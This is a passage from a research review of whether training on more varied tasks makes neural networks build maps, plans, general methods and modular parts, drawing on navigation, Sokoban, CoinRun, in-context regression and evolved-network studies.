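Wijmans and colleagues tested what the memory held by giving it to a second blind agent at the start of the same journey. The second agent avoided many of the first one's detours and reached an efficiency of 85 per cent, 13 percentage points better than similar agents that started with an empty memory. Memory from an untrained network was no better than an empty one. The transplanted memory worked just as well for the return journey, which suggests that it was more like a map than a list of moves. However, the researchers had trained the second agent to use such memories, so the experiment shows that the information was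 there in a usable form, but not whether the first agent would have used it in the same way.

The researchers also trained a separate network to draw a floor plan from the agent's memory. The overlap between the predicted and true plans averaged 32.5 per cent, compared with 12.5 per cent for memory from an untrained agent. The predicted plans were rough, and some of their detail probably came from the drawing network rather than the agent's memory. For example, when an agent had followed one wall, the drawing often included a parallel wall, as expected if the network had learned what corridors look like.

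Wijmans and colleagues found no conclusive evidence of such maps in agents with a depth camera, although these agents had strictly more information than the blind ones. The researchers suspect that sight allowed easier solutions. If so, the blind agents learned maps because they had no easier way to navigate.

### What foraging agents remember

Simmons-Edler, Berg and colleagues (2025) later looked for similar memories in a more complex environment. In *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis*, they built ForageWorld, a set of randomly generated arenas of 96 by 96 squares, where an agent sees only a 9 by 11 window. The agent has to find food and water, sleep and avoid predators. Food runs out where it has eaten, so it needs to leave and come back later.

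Trained agents with recurrent memory first explored in widening loops, then returned to good places by fairly direct routes. When choosing where to feed again, they preferred places they had visited more recently and where they had seen more food and met fewer predators. Agents without recurrence got stuck in small loops and died sooner.

A linear decoder could read an agent's position from its memory at better than chance, for times up to 50 to 100 steps in the past or future. The researchers take this as evidence of memory and planning. The evidence for memory is strong because the agents' behaviour also supports it, but the evidence for planning is weaker, since an observer can often predict where an agent will go even if the agent has no plan. These agents periodically returned to their starting point, so if a decoder can tell that an agent is 40 squares north of the starting point, it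 can predict that the agent will probably be further south soon, even if the network represents no route.

An experimenter could separate the two by writing a different future position into the agent's memory and checking whether the agent goes there. The Sokoban researchers did the equivalent, and their results show that decoding can mislead. In the 2024 study, the probe for the agent's own direction had an F1 of 72 per cent, but intervening with it changed the agent's move only 7 per cent of the time. Taufeeque and colleagues found that such probes draw partly on channels that merely correlate with the plan.

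The ForageWorld agents were trained to report their own position relative to the start, as well as to earn reward. Without this extra objective, the decoder did no better than chance, and performance dropped in large arenas, although the agents moved about in much the same way. So the decodable sense of place in ForageWorld came from direct training on position rather than from reward alone.

### Good predictions without the underlying law

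Another view is that a capable network may be a large collection of narrow rules, each of which works in its own range of situations. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) offers some of the clearest evidence for this view. The networks in the paper learned to predict the next item in a sequence, without reinforcement learning, and never had to act on their predictions.

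One of these networks, a transformer, was trained on the positions of planets in simulated solar systems. It predicted orbits accurately, even in systems it hadn't seen. The researchers then trained it a little further, on a small dataset, to predict the force on each planet. A network that had learned Newton's laws should need very few examples for this. Its force predictions were poor, and the formulas that best described them did not resemble Newton's law of gravity. The best-fitting formula also changed depending on which solar systems were sampled.

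Their general test measures what a network assumes when it has little data. In the board game Othello, for example, different sequences of moves can lead to the same board. The researchers give every board a random label, 0 or 1, train the network briefly on a few examples, and look at its answers for other games. They repeat this with many random labellings and compute two scores:

R = P(same answer | same board)

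D = 1 − P(same answer | different boards)

A network that organises its knowledge around the board should score well on both R and D. A network that always outputs 0 would have a perfect R of 1 but a D of 0.

The Othello networks showed only a weak tendency to group games by board position. Instead, they grouped games by which moves were legal next, so they tended to treat two different boards alike if both allowed the same moves. This may reflect their training, since the legal moves are all the information a network needs for its next prediction.

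Vafa and colleagues tested how networks adapt to new tasks, while the Sokoban researchers tested what a network uses in the task it already performs. The results are compatible because the DRC could have an effective planning mechanism for pushing boxes and still be slow to learn a different task on the same board.

Reinforcement learning does not guarantee anything better than narrow rules either. Wijmans and colleagues also trained a blind agent in a single house with fixed coordinates. It memorised the shortest paths and always succeeded in that house, but it never succeeded in new ones.

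### Was it the number of levels?

The Sokoban results establish that model-free training can produce planning. They don't show that a broad range of tasks caused it, because several other features of the experiment also favour planning.

The tasks are not very broad. All 900,000 levels have the same rules, the same kind of goal and a fully visible board, and only the layout changes. Hasty moves also have unusually severe consequences in Sokoban, since one bad push can make a level unsolvable. An agent that could undo its mistakes would have less reason to look ahead.

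The DRC's design also suits the game. Its memory is a grid, so one square to the right on the board is also one step to the right in the memory, and the same weights can represent a push anywhere. When Guez and colleagues replaced this with an ordinary recurrent memory without a grid, the solve rate dropped from 99 to 74 per cent. A fully connected version also gained nothing from extra thinking time. The agent learned the rules for extending and erasing paths in training, but its designers had given it a memory well suited to representing them.

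Bush and colleagues report some evidence of planning in a non-recurrent network that plays Sokoban, and in a DRC that plays a simplified Pac-Man. This makes it less likely that the result is specific to one network or one puzzle, though both games use small grids. They say it is still unknown whether a generic agent can learn to plan in a generic environment.

Guez and colleagues varied the number of training levels, but they compared only how well the networks played. Researchers now know how a DRC represents a plan, so they could check whether a network trained on 1,000 levels has the same path channels as one trained on 900,000.

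The blind agents come closer to such a comparison, since the one trained in a single house memorised its routes while those trained in many houses built rough maps. But the single-house agent also had fixed coordinates, so it could tell from them exactly where it was in the building. In the main experiment, the coordinates reset every episode, so the agents couldn't do this even in a familiar house. Training an agent in one house with coordinates that reset every episode would show how much of the difference was due to the number of houses.

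## Does adding tasks change what a network learns?

The comparison between blind agents trained in one house and those trained in many changed more than the number of houses. A cleaner experiment would change only the number of tasks a network is trained on, then examine its internal structure. Researchers have done something close to this with a simple video game.

### CoinRun with 100 levels and with 100,000

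In CoinRun, a character starts at the left end of a level and has to reach a coin at the right end. Touching an obstacle kills the character, and the only reward is a fixed amount for collecting the coin. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced the game to measure how well agents cope with unfamiliar levels. As in Procgen, a random seed determines each level, so an experimenter can train one agent on 100 levels and another on 100,000, with the same rules and kinds of obstacle.

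In 2020, researchers trained a network on CoinRun for about 2 billion steps. The network has no memory and receives one small image at a time, with the character's speed drawn in one corner. It outputs a policy and an estimate of its chance of finishing the level. The researchers traced which activity in a hidden layer raised or lowered that estimate, then grouped the results into a few "features". One responded to coins, another to buzzsaws and another to enemies moving left.

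To check that the network used the buzzsaw feature, the researchers edited its weights so that later layers no longer received it. Across 10,000 levels, the agent's failures caused by buzzsaws rose from 0.37 to 12.76 per cent of levels, while failures caused by enemies hardly changed. The network must also have had other ways of detecting buzzsaws, because the agent failed 32.2 per cent of levels when the researchers made the buzzsaws invisible.

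They then trained two networks on each of seven sets of levels. Two researchers scored eight features of each network on whether the feature consistently picked out the same kind of object and whether its effect on the estimate made sense. The table shows the average scores.

| Training levels | New levels completed | Features judged interpretable |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63.0% | 20% |
| 300 | 67.3% | 13% |
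| 1,000 | 74.2% | 14% |
| 3,000 | 90.1% | 35% |
| 10,000 | 97.5% | 68% |
| 30,000 | 98.8% | 85% |
| 100,000 | 99.3% | 84% |

Every network completed more than 99 per cent of its own training levels, so these differences had almost no effect on training reward. The network trained on only 100 levels produced an estimate that rose smoothly as the character advanced, as if it had memorised how many steps were left. Its features detected background objects that were irrelevant to success.

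The scoring was subjective. For one network trained on 100 levels, one researcher judged 52.5 per cent of the features interpretable and the other 8.75 per cent. Nobody told the scorers how many levels each network had trained on, but they could sometimes guess, and they stopped scoring once the trend seemed clear. The overall rise is probably too large for these problems to explain, though the exact shape of the curve isn't reliable.

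The team proposed a "diversity hypothesis" based on these results: a network will usually develop readable features at a given level, such as colours, objects or rules, if and only if its training includes enough variety at that level. CoinRun varies the arrangement of its objects, and the team found readable features only in the layer that identifies objects. The game has only a few visual patterns, and the early layers seemed to have memorised combinations of colours. Its rules never change, and the later layers contained mixtures that the researchers couldn't decipher.

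The "only if" half of the hypothesis repeats the generalisation-pressure argument. The "if" half holds less strictly, because training doesn't push a network to represent variety that doesn't matter to the task. When the team trained a network on a version of CoinRun with randomly generated artwork, the images they produced to show what its units responded to were still shapeless clouds of colour. They suspect that an agent can use a few pixels to tell the objects apart, whatever the artwork. They described the hypothesis as highly unproven.

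Even if the hypothesis is right, it covers only part of the dispute. A feature that detects buzzsaws represents the present state. The network had no memory, so the experiment couldn't show whether more levels would also have produced memory, and the researchers didn't test for planning.

Direct tests of the hypothesis seem to be rare. Most later experiments have measured either generalisation in more complicated games or internal structure in much simpler tasks.

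### Spreading practice over more levels

Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues (2019), in *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning*, measured generalisation in the 16 Procgen games, which include a slightly different version of CoinRun. They trained agents on sets of 100 to 100,000 levels, always for 200 million steps, so agents with more levels got more variety but no more experience. The average number of steps per level fell from 2 million with 100 levels to 2,000 with 100,000.

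In almost every game, agents trained on few levels did much better on those levels than on new ones. Closing the gap took as many as 10,000 levels. In many games, once the training set passed a certain size, adding levels also raised agents' scores on their training levels, even though they had less practice on each. Cobbe and colleagues attribute this to the mixture of easy and hard levels, which works as a kind of curriculum. For their training scores to rise this way, agents must be learning things on one level that help them on others.

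A fixed order of levels can also hide a lack of generalisation. In a separate experiment, agents always played the same levels in the same order and moved on only after finishing each one. They became competent at the first several levels but did very badly when the order was random.

With 500 training levels, larger networks also did better on new levels, and a small network that researchers often used for older video games almost completely failed to learn. If an experimenter trains a small network on thousands of levels and finds no general solution inside it, the network may simply have been too small.

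### Tasks with something in common

Suppose an animal learns to tell red from blue using round berries. It can easily apply the same rule to long berries if its brain encodes colour in the same way for every shape. Johnston and Fusi (2023), in *Abstract representations emerge naturally in neural networks trained to perform multiple tasks*, call such an encoding abstract, and they tested whether adding tasks produces one.

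They described each stimulus by five hidden numbers and scrambled these into a complicated input with nearly 200 dimensions. They then trained a network on P yes-or-no tasks, each of which divided the five-dimensional space in two with a randomly placed flat boundary. To measure abstraction, they trained a linear classifier to read a new division from the network's activity, using stimuli from one half of the space, and tested it on the other half.

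With one task, the network's activity collapsed onto a single line, which was enough to give the right answer but little else. With eight tasks, the classifier was more than 90 per cent accurate in the half it hadn't seen. With nine, a similar test could recover the values of the hidden numbers quite accurately, although the network had learned only yes-or-no answers.

The explanation is mostly about dimensions. If **x** contains the five hidden numbers, the correct answers to all the tasks are

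sign(A**x**)

where each row of the matrix A defines one task. A has P rows, but all its answers depend on the same five numbers. Johnston and Fusi show that training strengthens about min(P, 5) independent directions in the network's activity. Once there are more tasks than hidden numbers, encoding those five numbers helps with every task at once.

The same study also tested tasks with almost nothing in common. Each task divided the space into a grid of blocks and assigned each block to "yes" or "no" at random, so the answer to one task was little help in predicting the answer to another. A network trained on 15 of these grid tasks did not develop a strongly abstract representation, but a network trained on 15 of the original tasks and more than 45 grid tasks still did.

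This is good evidence that the relationship between tasks matters more than their number. The network could share what it learned across 15 related tasks, whereas 15 unrelated ones mostly gave it more to memorise. The grid tasks also show how the diversity hypothesis could fail if "diverse" only meant "numerous".

In the main experiment, adding tasks also added feedback, because each stimulus came with the answer to every task. When Johnston and Fusi supplied the answer to only one task per stimulus, the classifier passed 90 per cent at 11 tasks instead of eight, so the extra feedback can't explain the whole effect. When they repeated the experiment with reinforcement learning, the networks learned the tasks less reliably but still developed abstract representations with about ten tasks. However, each task required only one decision about one stimulus, so the experiment didn't reward memory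 or planning.

### From memorised tasks to a general method

A network that performs well on many tasks might have learned a general method or just memorised the tasks. In most experiments it is hard to tell which, because nobody knows exactly how a perfect memoriser would behave. *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression* (Raventós, Paul and colleagues, 2023) uses a problem simple enough to calculate how a perfect memoriser and the general method would each behave.

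In a one-dimensional version, each task has a hidden slope w, and each target is y = wx plus some noise. A transformer sees a few examples of x and y and has to predict the next y. Suppose training included only slopes of 1 and 3, and the new task has a slope of 2.5. The ideal memoriser assumes that the slope must be one it has seen. It weights each known slope w by

exp(−Σ(y − wx)² / 2σ²)

where σ² is the variance of the noise, and averages them. The ideal general method, ridge regression, estimates the slope directly from the examples:

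ŵ = Σxy / (Σx² + σ²)

If the examples are (1, 2.5) and (2, 5) and σ² is 0.25, the memoriser's estimate is almost exactly 3, while ridge regression gives about 2.4. With more examples, the ridge estimate would move closer to 2.5 and the memoriser's would stay at 3.

The actual tasks each had eight hidden numbers, and the transformer received up to 16 examples. It trained on 128 million sequences in total, whatever the number of tasks. With up to about 64 tasks, it behaved like the ideal memoriser and did badly on new tasks. With more tasks, it gradually moved towards ridge regression.

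The researchers then increased the number of sequences per task. With fewer than about 16,000 tasks, the extra practice encouraged memorising, as one would expect. But beyond a threshold between 16,384 and 32,768 tasks, it brought the network closer to ridge regression, even though memorising would have given a lower training error. At that threshold, the training tasks were still far from covering all possible tasks. When the researchers doubled the number of hidden numbers, the threshold only roughly doubled, while the space of possible tasks grew exponentially.

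Increasing the capacity of a small network raised the number of tasks it needed before it stopped memorising, presumably because it could memorise more. A training penalty on large weights lowered that number but also reduced performance somewhat. In Procgen, by contrast, a larger network did better on unseen levels, so network size has no single effect on generalisation.

*In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) explains the switch as a trade-off between accuracy and complexity. A memoriser fits the training data better but has to store every task, so its complexity grows with the number of tasks, while a general method's does not. If training initially favours simple solutions, the network uses the general method until it has seen enough data for the memoriser's better fit to outweigh its complexity. A mathematical model of this trade-off,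 with three adjustable constants, predicted the networks' outputs almost perfectly throughout training, in regression and two other kinds of problem.

A network can therefore find a general method and later lose it as memorising takes over. Wurgaft and colleagues observed this with intermediate numbers of tasks. The time before memorising took over grew more than proportionally with the number of tasks.

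Raventós and colleagues tested whether networks above the threshold had failed to memorise only because they hadn't trained for long enough. They trained some small networks four times longer, and the threshold didn't move. This is evidence for a lasting difference, but if the time needed to memorise grows quickly with the number of tasks, the threshold could look permanent in any experiment of limited length.

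Other studies suggest that what a network learns depends on more than the number of tasks. Goddard, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?*, varied both the number of training tasks and how different they were from one another. With greater variety, their transformers changed from a specialised solution to one that worked across the entire space of tasks. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) reports that a component which recognises tasks can either memorise or generalise, depending on its capacity and the diversity of the tasks. So finding such a component wouldn't show that a network had merely memorised.

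Some networks may also lose more accuracy on familiar tasks than others as they learn to generalise. *In-context Learning of Single-index Targets* (2026) compares two simplified learners, one that works with fixed features and another that learns its own. With 1.2 million training prompts in total, increasing the number of tasks from 24 to 192 narrowed the performance gap between familiar and new tasks for both. The learner with fixed features became less accurate on familiar tasks, while the other mainly improved on new ones.

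These regression networks all learned from correct answers, and nobody appears to have established an equivalent threshold in reinforcement learning. In CoinRun, success on new levels rose from 74 to 97 per cent as the number of training levels increased from 1,000 to 10,000, which could be a more gradual version of the same switch or just steady improvement. An experimenter could test this by training for longer at each number of levels and checking whether performance on new levels falls when there are few training levels and rises when there are many. Bandit problems, which networks can learn to solve within an episode, would suit this test even better because the ideal memoriser and the ideal general method can both be calculated.

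### When tasks get in each other's way

Tasks that share a network also share its parameters, so an update that helps with one may hurt another. Suppose a network has two parameters. One task would improve fastest if they changed in the direction g₁ = (3, 1), and another if they changed in the direction g₂ = (−2, 1). These gradients conflict, because

g₁ · g₂ = −6 + 1 = −5

is negative. Adding them gives an update of (1, 2). For a small step, the improvement in each task is proportional to the dot product of its own gradient with the update, which is 5 for the first task and 0 for the second. The second task learns nothing.

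Gradient projection removes the part of each task's gradient that directly opposes the other's, then adds the results. Here, the update becomes (0.5, 3.5), which improves the first task by 5 and the second by 2.5. However, *Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning Enables Parameter Scaling* (McLean, Chatzaroulas and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work in which such methods did not significantly outperform simple training with good regularisation. Tasks do conflict, but this may not be what limits performance in practice.

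A reinforcement learning agent's data also changes as its policy changes, and the agent often learns to predict future reward from targets based on its own earlier predictions. *Sparsity-Driven Plasticity in Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning* (2025) links these moving targets to a loss of "plasticity", the ability to keep learning. This problem gets worse over time, and the agent may stop improving too early or become unstable.

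Researchers look for two signs of it inside the network. One is dormant units, which barely respond to any input. The other is a drop in the rank of the network's representation, which is the number of independent directions in which its activity varies. If 500 units always rise and fall together, the rank is one, and later layers can distinguish situations only by the level of that shared activity.

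A falling rank could mean that a network is losing information or that it is learning what its tasks have in common. In Johnston and Fusi's experiments, the network trained on one task had lost most of the information in its input. The network trained on ten tasks also had far fewer strong directions than its input, but it had kept the five that its tasks required.

More tasks may also keep units from becoming dormant. McLean and colleagues trained agents to control a simulated robot arm on sets of 10, 25 or 50 tasks, such as closing a door, picking up an object and pressing the button on a coffee machine. The agents received a label for the current task. With 10 tasks, wider networks had a larger share of dormant units. With 50 tasks, even the widest networks, with 4,096 units per layer, had almost none. The results with 25 tasks fit this pattern.

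McLean and colleagues suggest that a large network has spare units when there are few tasks, and that adding tasks makes it use them. They add that small variations within each task, such as the position of an object, may also have contributed to the improvement. The 50-task agents also trained for 100 million steps instead of 20 million. This extra training is unlikely to explain the improvement, because plasticity usually deteriorates over longer training, but the experiment doesn't rule it out.

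Active units are also weak evidence of rich structure, because a network that learned fifty separate routines could have as many active units as one that learned a single shared mechanism. Dormant units did not necessarily mean worse performance either. Even with 10 tasks, wider networks generally succeeded more often despite having more dormant units.

Another experiment in the same paper suggests that the extra capacity is mainly useful for predicting future reward. Each agent had one network for choosing actions and another, called the critic, for predicting future reward. On the 10-task set, shrinking the critic reduced performance substantially, while shrinking the action network made little difference. The critic has to predict the results of actions in every task, which may require more capacity than choosing the actions does.

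### More tasks or a harder world

Adding tasks often makes the world harder too, so the effects of the two changes can be difficult to separate. *Evolution of Integrated Causal Structures in Animats* (Albantakis, Hintze and colleagues, 2014) separated them in a very small setting. Its simple simulated agents evolved by selection and mutation over 60,000 generations, without reinforcement learning. Each agent had two sensors, two motors and at most four internal elements that could be on or off, so the maximum network size was fixed.

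The agents had to catch falling blocks of some sizes and avoid others. Each sensor detected only whether a block was directly above it, and there was a gap of one unit between the two. A block three units wide could therefore activate both at once, while a smaller one couldn't. The researchers evolved 50 separate lines of agents for each of four tasks:

| Blocks to catch | Blocks to avoid | What the agent has to remember | Average final score |
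|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | Direction only; one glance can reveal size | 94% |
| 1 | 2 | Direction and size | 94% |
| 1 and 4 | 2 and 3 | About as much as for 1 against 2 | 83% |
| 3 and 6 | 4 and 5 | At least three time steps | 80% |

They measured internal complexity by counting "concepts", groups of one or more elements whose causal role doesn't reduce to the roles of their parts. They also measured integration, or how much a network's causal structure would change if the network were cut into separate parts. These measures come from a theory of consciousness, but using them to describe a small circuit doesn't require accepting the theory.

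Distinguishing blocks of sizes 1 and 2 produced more concepts than distinguishing sizes 1 and 3, although both tasks involved two kinds of block and agents scored equally well on them. Among agents with similar scores, going from two kinds of block to four made only a marginal difference when the memory requirement stayed about the same. The task that needed the longest memory produced the most concepts and the most integration.

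The researchers also disabled one sensor in the easiest task, so an agent could no longer tell the blocks' sizes apart at a glance. Agents with restricted sensors or motors evolved more concepts and more integrated networks. This result is particularly clear because disabling the sensor changed what the agents could observe without changing the number of kinds of block. It fits Irpan and Song's argument that hidden information creates a need for memory.

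These results are partly due to the agents' small size. With only four internal elements, an agent that needed a longer memory had few alternatives to connecting them in feedback loops. A large network has room for other solutions. The results are also about how tightly the parts of a network depend on one another, not whether the network contains a predictive model.

A much larger experiment at DeepMind also separated complexity from the number of tasks. *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (2023) describes the Adaptive Agent, which learns unfamiliar tasks in a simulated three-dimensional world within a few attempts. The researchers compared training in an empty room with training across many room layouts, while accounting for the total number of tasks. In the empty room, performance began to fall when the agent's transformer grew beyond 42 million parameters. With many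 layouts, it kept improving up to at least 75 million.

The extra capacity helped only when the world was complicated enough, and having many tasks in an empty room didn't make up for the lack of walls. The comparison measured only performance, so it can't show whether the larger networks used their capacity for maps, plans or something else.

### More environments for language models

Since 2025, several groups have varied the number of environments they use to train language models by reinforcement learning. An environment here is usually a program that generates problems and checks the answers, or a simulated set of software tools. *Scalable Environments Drive Generalizable Agents* (2026) points out that researchers use "environment scaling" for different changes: collecting more attempts in a fixed benchmark, adding tasks under fixed rules, or building new worlds with different rules.

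*RLVE* (2025) isolates the effect of the number of environments better than most experiments. It trained four language models on progressively larger collections of environments, kept the rest of the set-up identical, and tested the models on 50 environments held out of training. All four models did better when trained on larger collections. A shortage of data in the smaller collections is unlikely to explain this, since even one environment can generate unlimited problems.

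In *A Deep Dive into Scaling RL for Code Generation* (2026), a model trained on 20,000 artificial problems from four environments did better on unfamiliar mathematics tests than one trained on 25,000 real programming problems. The comparison changed both the number of environments and the problems themselves, so either could explain the result.

Other studies report that the benefit shrinks as the collection grows. In *EnvFactory* (2026), models gained more when the number of tool-use environments increased from 50 to 75 than from 75 to 85. But the first step added 25 environments and the second only 10, so we would expect a smaller gain from the second even if each environment helped equally.

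*Agent-World* (2026) covers a much wider range, from 0 to 1,978 training environments. Over that range, the average score on four tests of tool use rose from 18.4 to 38.5 per cent, and the score on a web-search test rose from 7 to 47 per cent. Part of the gain comes from training the model in any environments at all, since the starting point had none. But scores also rose markedly from 10 environments to 100 and from 100 to 500, with smaller improvements after that.

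*Agent-World* suggests that the early gains came from covering important patterns of interaction. A model could handle these patterns by learning a general way to use unfamiliar tools or a separate routine for each pattern. In either case, test scores would rise quickly, then flatten once most of the patterns in the tests had appeared in training.

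## Do separate parts form for separate skills?

A language model that learns to use hundreds of software tools could develop a separate routine for each kind of tool, one routine for all of them, or a network in which every skill depends on every connection. Test scores wouldn't show which had formed. johnswentworth expected large-scale training in complex environments to produce separate parts, largely because of evidence from simulated evolution, but that evidence depends on details of the simulations. The selection theorems also don't show whether separate parts form, because they concern what an agent must remember and not how it arranges its memories.

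### Wiring, function and information

A network has modular wiring if its units fall into groups with many connections inside each group and few between them. It has modular function if disabling one group ruins one skill and leaves the rest intact. A network can also hold separable information, which means only that a probe can read each fact independently of the others.

Suppose an agent in the two-room maze has to remember whether the door needs a push or a pull, and whether the lamp is in the north or the south room. Write a = 1 for push and −1 for pull, and b = 1 for north and −1 for south. A tidy network could keep a in one unit and b in another. A mixed network could instead keep

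u = a + b and v = a − b

The mixed network still holds both facts, because a = (u + v)/2 and b = (u − v)/2, and a linear probe would read them perfectly. But the two networks respond differently to damage. Silencing the tidy network's first unit makes the agent forget the door but not the lamp. Setting u to zero in the mixed network makes the agent forget both facts when a and b are equal, and neither when they differ.

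Even a direct search for modules can give different results depending on the method. An experimenter can group units by the inputs that drive them or by the outputs they affect, and the groups may not match. Researchers found modular structure in trained networks, but when they repeated the analysis with another measure, they reportedly found no more than would be expected by chance.

### What Nayebi's corollaries establish

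According to Nayebi's theorem on memory, an agent with low regret can rarely confuse histories that call for opposite, clear-cut bets. His Corollary 3 applies this to tests that come in blocks, such as bets about doors and bets about lamps. If block i makes up a fraction pᵢ of all the tests, the probability that the agent confuses two histories that a test from that block would separate is at most

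2δ̄ / (pᵢc)

where δ̄ is again the average regret and c is about 0.89 when the better side of each bet wins at least 90 per cent of the time. The proof is short. The overall regret is a weighted average of the regret in each block, so the regret within block i can't exceed δ̄/pᵢ, and the memory theorem then applies to that block alone.

With a regret of 0.01, the limit is about 0.045 for a block that contains half the tests and 0.45 for a block with 5 per cent of them. For a block with 1 per cent, the limit is above 1 and rules out nothing. An agent can therefore do well on average while remembering almost nothing that is useful only for a rare skill.

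Nayebi calls the result "informational modularity", and the word "informational" matters because a memory can satisfy the corollary without having a separate part for each skill. The mixed memory distinguishes all four situations in the maze, so it satisfies the corollary just as the tidy one does, although neither of its units is dedicated to the door or the lamp. The blocks don't need to correspond to skills either. If someone split the tests into three alphabetical groups, the same bound would hold for each group, but nobody would expect the agent to have a separate component for each one.

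In his discussion, Nayebi goes further and includes "modular specialization" among the regularities that should appear across architectures as agents become more capable. If he means separate components, the corollary doesn't support this claim, because it shows only that the distinctions each block tests must be preserved somewhere in memory.

His convergence corollary has a similar limit because it matches two agents' memories only up to relabelling. Going from (a, b) to (u, v) is a relabelling, so a tidy agent and a mixed agent count as having converged. Real agents also may not meet the corollary's assumption that memories are minimal. The RL²-style networks that Kuo and colleagues examined seemed to retain more information than the optimal beliefs required.

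### Evolution under changing goals

The best-known evidence that varied goals create separate parts comes from Nadav Kashtan and Uri Alon's *Spontaneous evolution of modularity and network motifs* (2005). In one experiment, they evolved small neural networks that took as input a grid of eight pixels, four wide and two high. The left and right halves each had their own set of patterns that counted as an object. When the goal was always to detect whether both halves contained an object, the networks evolved without clearly separate parts. When the goal kept switching between this and detecting whether at least one half contained an object, the networks evolved one group of units for each half and a small final stage that combined the groups' outputs.

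The networks received no signal about which goal applied, so evolution had to change them after every switch. In a network with separate detectors for left and right, only the final stage has to change.

Kashtan, Mayo and colleagues studied the effect in a model simple enough to solve exactly (*An Analytically Solvable Model for Rapid Evolution of Modular Structure*, 2009). An example with two weights shows one way it can arise. Suppose a network's left output is w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, where x₁ is the left input and x₂ the right, and the correct output is always x₁. If both inputs are always 1, any weights that sum to 1 give the correct output, including 0.5 and 0.5. Suppose a new goal then sets x₂ to −1, which requires w₁ − w₂ = 1. Only w₁ = 1 and w₂ = 0 satisfies both goals, so the network must remove the link from the right input to the left output. The new goal helps because it includes a combination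 of inputs that the old one left out, and training on both goals at once would work equally well.

Other researchers have had trouble reproducing the effect. In 2022, a group repeated the eight-pixel experiment and got tangled networks under both fixed and changing goals, across a range of mutation rates, population sizes and selection methods. They hadn't copied the original selection method exactly, but they doubted that this detail should matter if the effect is general. They suspected that switching back and forth between the same two goals can favour a tangled network that happens to be good at that switch. They proposed drawing many random goals from the same sub-problems and never repeating one.

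Someone later tried a version of this with a network that read two handwritten digits and predicted their sum. Changing how much each digit counted during training shifted an improvised measure of modularity by about a fifth across roughly four runs, but the experimenter was unhappy with the measure.

*Antagonistic Coevolution Drives Whack-a-Mole Sensitivity in Gene Regulatory Networks* reports that simulated gene networks didn't become more modular when faced with alternating targets, under any combination of parameters. Alternating the targets for only half of the relevant genes made no difference.

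How mutations change connections may explain some of these discrepancies. In *Mutation Rules and the Evolution of Sparseness and Modularity in Biological Systems*, Friedlander, Mayo and colleagues (2013) compared mutations that add a random number to a connection's strength with mutations that multiply the strength by a random number. A connection of strength 0.01 stays near zero if a mutation multiplies it by 1.5, but not if it adds 0.5. Multiplication therefore tends to keep weak connections weak. When particular inputs mattered only to particular outputs, they found that multiplication led to modular networks and addition didn't. Gradient descent also adds to connections, but in amounts that depend on the error, so neither rule describes it well.

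These experiments also differ from reinforcement learning because a goal-conditioned agent can keep the same parameters when the goal changes. Being easy to rewire therefore gives it no advantage, which weakens the analogy. Separate parts could still help during training, when updates for different tasks conflict, but that is a different argument from Kashtan and Alon's.

### A price on connections

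Clune, Mouret and Lipson (2013), in *The evolutionary origins of modularity*, produced modular networks without changing the goal. They used a version of the same eight-pixel problem, always with "left and right" as the goal. In 50 runs they selected networks for accuracy alone. In another 50 they also favoured short connections, though this preference affected selection only a quarter of the time.

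They measured modular wiring with a score called Q, which is the share of connections that stay inside groups minus the share expected by chance. If two groups have equal numbers of connections, chance would put half of the connections inside them. Q is then 0.4 if nine connections in ten stay inside. After 25,000 generations, the two kinds of selection had produced quite different networks:

| Measure | Accuracy only | Accuracy and connection cost |
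|---|---|---|
| Typical Q | 0.18 | 0.42 |
| Runs that put left and right inputs in different groups | 0% | 56% |
| Runs with one unit that perfectly answers the left question and another the right | 0% | 39% |
| Typical accuracy | 98% | 100% |

The second and third rows matter most here because they show whether the groups matched the sub-problems. They often did, but far from always, even on a task that divides neatly in half.

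Clune and colleagues then searched for the most accurate network at each combination of cost and modularity. They found perfectly accurate networks throughout the range, including many with high cost and low modularity, which helps explain why selection for accuracy alone doesn't lead to modules. Among perfectly accurate networks below a certain cost, those with lower costs tended to be more modular.

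Modular networks also adapted faster. In additional runs, the researchers took networks that had mastered "left and right" and switched the goal to "left or right". Networks that had evolved with a connection cost typically needed 3 generations to adapt, compared with 65 for the others. When the goal switched from "or" to "and", they typically needed 12, compared with 222.5. The connection cost still applied after the switch, so modular wiring may not explain the whole difference.

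In these simulations, changing goals produced modular networks when the goals switched often enough. At its strongest, the effect was about as large as the connection cost's, and combining the two gave the highest scores. So the 2005 result seems to need favourable conditions, but it isn't simply an error.

The connection cost increased Q, though by less, even on a problem with no natural halves, which required information from all eight pixels at once. This shows that some modular wiring results only from the pressure to use fewer connections, not from separate skills. Difficult tasks can also push networks towards integration. Among the small block-catching agents studied by Albantakis and colleagues, the task that needed the longest memory produced the most integrated networks.

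### Recurrent networks with many tasks

Neuroscientists have come closer to testing how training on many tasks affects a single network. In *Task representations in neural networks trained to perform many cognitive tasks*, Guangyu Robert Yang, Madhura Joglekar and colleagues (2019) trained single recurrent networks on 20 tasks like those given to laboratory animals. In one task, the network sees a direction and must respond towards it. In others, it must wait before responding, respond in the opposite direction, or compare two signals.

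The researchers measured how much each unit's activity varied within each task, then grouped units with similar profiles. They found clusters that specialised in particular processes, and disabling a cluster mainly harmed the tasks that used it, which is evidence of modular function.

The networks could also sometimes perform a task by combining the instructions for other tasks. For example, subtracting the instruction for "respond" from the one for "wait, then respond" leaves roughly an instruction to wait. Adding that to the instruction for "respond in the opposite direction" made the network wait and then respond in the opposite direction.

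In *Flexible multitask computation in recurrent networks utilizes shared dynamical motifs*, Driscoll, Shenoy and Sussillo (2024) found that recurrent networks trained on many tasks reuse patterns in how their activity changes over time. They called these patterns dynamical motifs. For example, tasks that required the network to remember a direction shared a ring of stable activity patterns, with each point on the ring standing for a direction. If a network can bring its activity onto this ring, it doesn't have to learn a new way to remember directions for each task.

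A motif is a pattern in the activity of the whole network, so it doesn't need its own group of units. Driscoll and colleagues found that when the units' outputs could only be positive, clusters of units implemented the motifs, and disabling those clusters damaged particular abilities. So whether a reusable skill occupies a separable part can depend on the kind of unit the designers choose, even when the tasks are the same.

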